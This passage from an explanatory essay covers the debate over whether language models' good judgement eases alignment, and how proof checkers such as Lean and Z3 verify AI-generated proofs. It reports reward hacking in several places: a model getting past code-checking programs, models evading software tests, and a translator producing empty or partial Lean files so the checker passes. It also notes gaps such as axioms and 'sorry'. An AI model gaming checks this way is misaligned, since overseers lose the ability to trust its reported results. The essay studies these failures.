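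Yudkowsky rejected the criticism that he had expected machines to misunderstand people. In a note added to his essay in May 2024, he wrote that the complexity of human values matters for what one has to get a superintelligence to *want*, not for what it could predict or understand. Older texts support him. Soares warned in the abstract of his 2016 paper that a machine able to understand its designers' intentions would not necessarily act on them. MIRI made the same point in its technical agenda, which Barnett quotes, with an analogy: people understand that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction but use contraceptives anyway.

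So the writers did predict systems that understand without obeying, and the remaining argument is about how much GPT-4's good judgement matters. One critic replied that a program could always have phoned a stranger to ask what is good, and nobody thought this solved any part of the problem. Soares answered that the difficulty had always been to find a description of what is good that remains reliable when a powerful system searches for whatever best fits that description, not to answer everyday moral questions.

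Barnett's best reply is that this sets a higher standard than the original essay, in which Yudkowsky wrote about capturing all the judgements that "you would make". An ordinary person's brain already contains those judgements. Barnett also stresses that GPT-4, unlike a stranger on the phone, carried out instructions as people intended them. A year later, he wrote more simply that many people writing about AI safety around 2015 expected a general AI to receive one goal and pursue it rigidly to an extreme, but that language models do not usually treat instructions that way.

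On that last point the evidence favours Barnett. Bensinger has acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky did not expect machines to handle language so well so early, and the broom poorly describes how a current model responds to a request for water. But Barnett's proposal to use a model's judgement as the value function would make that judgement another measure to optimise. A system trained to score well on it might find outcomes that the judging model rates highly and people would hate, much as GPT-5.6 Sol found ways past the programs that checked its code. GPT-4's sensible answers to ordinary questions do not show how reliable its judgement would be when another system is trained to score well on it.

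## Learned systems with a proof checker

A language model may associate Christmas with longer bakery hours, but nothing guarantees that its conclusions follow from its premises. A theorem prover gives that guarantee, but its search for a proof may take impossibly long. Researchers now often combine the two by having the learned system propose a proof and a strict logical program check it.

Pairing a learned system with a proof checker works because checking a proof is much easier than finding one. The learned system chooses the steps, so the checker only has to test each step of the finished proof against the rules.

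### One round with Lean

Lean is a programming language in which people, or language models, can write proofs for a computer to check. Its kernel, a small program at its core, accepts a proof only if every step follows by the rules. This is the bread robot's argument about toast in Lean, with a mistake in the last line:

```
theorem toast (Sunday Shut Toast : Prop)
    (h1 : Sunday → Shut) (h2 : Shut → Toast) (h3 : Sunday) :
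    Toast :=
  h2 h3
```

The first line introduces three statements. The premises are named h1, h2 and h3, the conclusion is "Toast", and the proof follows ":=". Lean treats a proof of "if P then Q" as a function that turns a proof of P into a proof of Q. Here a model has applied h2, "if the bakery is shut, the family eats toast", directly to h3, "it is Sunday".

A reader would accept "It is Sunday, so the family eats toast" in English, and the conclusion is correct. Lean rejects the same step because `h2` needs a proof that the bakery is shut and `h3` proves only that it is Sunday. The error message describes this mismatch, and a program passes the message back to the model. The model can then change the last line to `h2 (h1 h3)`, which first derives that the bakery is shut, and Lean accepts the proof.

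Using an error message well is a skill in itself. *Sequent-Prover* compares a small language model before and after training with Z3, the consistency checker described earlier. When Z3 reported an unknown name, the trained model moved the missing definition to the right place and changed nothing else. The untrained model tended to resubmit nearly the same program, sometimes until it ran out of turns.

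A proof checker is useful because it is rigid, the trait for which writers mocked logical machines. It rejects a wrong step however fluently the step is written. One project listed on Reservoir, an index of Lean software, therefore takes proofs from AI agents without having to trust them. It has the kernel recheck every contribution, so that "a careless or even adversarial agent cannot poison the library". This claim is slightly too confident, because Lean also lets an author add new axioms or write "sorry" in place of a missing proof. Someone must therefore check that a finished proof relies on neither.

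Proofs in ordinary prose have no such safeguard. In February 2026, OpenAI published an internal model's attempts at ten research-level problems. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledges that the correctness of such attempts is hard to establish without expert review. According to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*, the company thought at least five attempts were probably right, but experts had found an error in one it had been confident about.

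### AlphaProof

The best-known early success came at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students. Google DeepMind (2024) announced that its systems AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 had together solved four of the six problems, a silver medallist's score. AlphaProof solved three of the four, including the hardest problem in the competition.

*Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025), published in *Nature*, describes AlphaProof's method. A language model translated about a million problems into some 80 million formal statements in Lean, often writing many versions of the same problem. AlphaProof then tried to prove or disprove them. When Lean accepted a proof, training made AlphaProof more likely to repeat the steps that led to it.

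Lean is a better source of rewards than the software tests that some models learned to evade, because a model cannot normally produce a valid proof by skipping the reasoning. Mistranslated problems do little harm during training, since correctly proving the wrong statement is still good practice for the model.

People translated the competition problems into Lean by hand, and the system needed several days of computation (Science Media Centre Spain, *An AI system could win a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad*, 2025). Human contestants get two sessions of four and a half hours.

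### Hundreds of manuscripts

On 1 August 2026 OpenAI published ten results from an internal model on problems that had been open for at least ten years. Quartz (2026) reports that every result came with a Lean proof containing no "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, the model produced the mathematical arguments, and OpenAI helped to prepare the manuscripts and formalise the proofs.

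On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 more manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, and the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's computation. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, many of the proofs came with Lean versions, and OpenAI warned that the rest might contain errors.

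The warning proved justified within a day. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts after someone found a sign error in a proof, and that it revised fourteen others. About 42% of the main results had a Lean version at that point. *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) reports that none of the three withdrawn manuscripts had one.

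Three withdrawals out of 722 are weak evidence of the true error rate, because few specialists can have read much of the collection in a day. A Lean proof also can't verify other claims about the release, such as OpenAI's statement that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. According to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, the mathematician Andrew Sutherland told *Scientific American* that people should treat this claim as unverified until they can use the model themselves. Lean also can't determine whether a result is new or important.

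### Solvers as tools

A language model can also use a logical program as a tool for ordinary reasoning problems. The model in *Sequent-Prover* translates a problem into formulas and asks Z3 whether the premises are consistent with a claim, and then whether they are consistent with its denial. The two answers together determine the verdict:

| Premises and claim | Premises and denial | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
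| Consistent | Inconsistent | The claim follows |
| Inconsistent | Consistent | The denial follows |
| Consistent | Consistent | The premises leave the question open |
| Inconsistent | Inconsistent | The premises contradict each other |

A prover that tested only the denial would report a proof in the last case, just as the bread robot "proved" that it could fly.

The last row can also expose a model's own mistakes. In one problem, the premises implied that an animal called Rockie was a rabbit or a squirrel, and the question was whether Rockie was a turtle. The expected answer was "uncertain", because the premises did not rule out a rabbit being a turtle. The untrained model added a premise that rabbits are not turtles and answered "false". The trained model added similar premises, but found that Z3 ruled out both the claim and its denial. It removed its additions and gave the expected answer.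 Outside a logic exercise, most people would want the program to assume that rabbits are not turtles.

That example and the contradictory problem described earlier are selected transcripts, so they don't show how often the model manages this. The broader tests used 7,254 problems from 37 collections, with four attempts at each. Training raised the accuracy of a model with 4 billion parameters from 85.6% to 97.0%. The share of problems it got right on all four attempts rose from 64.1% to 91.7%. For a model with 27 billion parameters, that share rose only from 97.7% to 98.6%. Every version could use Z3, so these figures measure the benefit of training a model to use the solver rather than the benefit of having it.

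Allen's Belnap computer, which tolerates contradictions, consults a language model about basic statements. In a test on the safety of medicines, with 228 sentences entered as facts and 712 inferred from them, the program found 92 contradictions. For example, the stored sentences implied that opioids are not addictive and that beta-blockers are safe for people with asthma, both dangerous errors. Each contradiction affected only the statements connected with it.

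In this system, the language model supplies judgements about facts instead of proposing proofs. The logic guarantees that the program reasons correctly from those judgements, but not that the judgements are right.

### The translation gap

A proof checker confirms only that a proof establishes the formal statement it was given. If that statement doesn't capture the intended question, the proof can be correct and still not answer it.

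A very small difference between a problem and its Lean translation can change the answer. The equation x³ + y³ = z³ has no solution in positive whole numbers. But Lean's natural numbers include 0, so a translation that allows any natural numbers has the solution 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Subtraction causes similar trouble, because 2 − 3 equals 0 in Lean's natural numbers. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), which describes a collection of open problems written in Lean, counts 103 mistranslations that came from overlooking how Lean represents numbers and operations, 35% of all the mistranslations it classified.

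A mistranslation that makes a theorem false is less dangerous than one that makes it easier to prove. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) uses the example of the theorem that a continuous function on a compact set reaches a maximum. On the number line, a compact set is one that is bounded and includes its end points, such as all the numbers from 0 to 1. The empty set is also compact, but it has no point at which a function could reach a maximum, so a translation that omits "non-empty" is false and any attempt to prove it will fail. When a mistranslation makes the statement easier to prove, the checker accepts a trivial result under the name of a deep theorem. In a pilot study on graduate-level mathematics, 19% of a leading system's translations changed the meaning in some way.

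Reward hacking also occurs when a model satisfies the checker without translating the theorem. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) describes a system that counted a translation as successful if Lean reported no errors. In its first run, all five translations were empty files, which contain no errors. The developers added a rule against empty files, and further rules as new problems appeared. One later file had a correct definition but no theorem, and another contained only half of the statement.

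The prompt in *AI-Assisted Auto-formalization for Trustworthy Scientific Computing* (2026) instructs the model to leave a difficult proof unfinished rather than weaken the statement, because "a faithful sorry is worth more than a dishonest theorem". But no program can check in general whether two formal statements mean the same thing, let alone whether a formal statement matches an English sentence. In *MathAdv* (2026), a second language model and a human expert therefore compare each translation with the original, and another expert makes a final check.

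Lean still saves those experts a lot of work. The ten August results fill a 249-page document, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026). Someone checking the translations needs to read only the formal statements and any new definitions they use, because the kernel checks the proofs.

Outside mathematics, stating what to prove is often the hard part. Programmers have proved that seL4, the core of an operating system, behaves as its specification requires. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) reports that the programmers had to revise the specification many times before it described what they intended. They had a fairly definite idea of what an operating system should do, but most everyday questions, such as whether an apology was sincere or which school would suit a child, have no formal statement that everyone would accept. A proof checker would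 also have approved the bread robot's plan to demolish the living room, because the plan provably left no dust there.

### Which half deserves the credit

The success of these hybrids has revived the old argument over symbolic AI and learning. Gary Marcus, who has long argued for combining the two, claimed in a 2025 essay that recent models had "accidentally vindicated neurosymbolic AI". According to The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer*, his reason was that they increasingly use symbolic tools, such as programs that run code, to overcome the limits of language models alone. AlphaProof fits his case well because it depended on Lean both for its reward in training and for the guarantee that its finished proofs were correct.

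The opposing view draws on "The Bitter Lesson", a 2019 essay by Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Sutton argued that in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, general methods that take advantage of more computing power had repeatedly outperformed programs built on human knowledge. He named search and learning as two such methods, and AlphaProof uses both. On this view, Lean is like the rules of chess, which determine whether a move is legal but not whether it is good, and the hard part is choosing good steps, which AlphaProof learned to do.

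Sutton's defenders can also cite a system that used no proof checker. In July 2025, an experimental OpenAI model solved five of that year's six Olympiad problems, enough for a gold medal, writing its proofs in English without Lean or any other tool. Three former medallists graded the proofs for OpenAI. Marcus called the achievement impressive but asked what it had cost and how the model had been built, which OpenAI did not disclose.

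That result shows that a learned system can do difficult mathematics without a symbolic tool, but people may still need one to trust the mathematics. Three graders could read proofs of five competition problems, but nobody can quickly referee 722 research manuscripts. Lean would have caught a slip like the sign error in October. If learned systems eventually make so few mistakes that checking rarely finds one, Marcus's argument will be much weaker.

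Neither side's evidence supports McCarthy's more ambitious hope of a program that decides what to do by proof. In AlphaProof, logic determines whether a step is valid, but the reasons for trying it are in the network's parameters, and no one has written them as sentences.
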